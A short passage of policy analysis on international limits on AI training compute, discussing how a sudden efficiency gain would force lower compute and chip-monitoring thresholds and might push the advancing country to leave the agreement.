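A sudden improvement in training methods would be harder to handle. If an advance as large as the transformer made every calculation seven times as productive, an agency with emergency powers could cut the training limit from 10^24 operations to about 1.4 × 10^23 the next day. To keep the same level of protection, it would also have to lower the threshold for unmonitored chips from 16 H100s to two or three, and nobody could find every cluster that small.

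The country that made the advance would also have the strongest reason to leave the agreement. Its partners might not know about the advance until it gave notice, unless inspectors had seen the training run or a separate alert channel had warned them. Shared tests could help them judge the size of the advance but could not stop the country from leaving.
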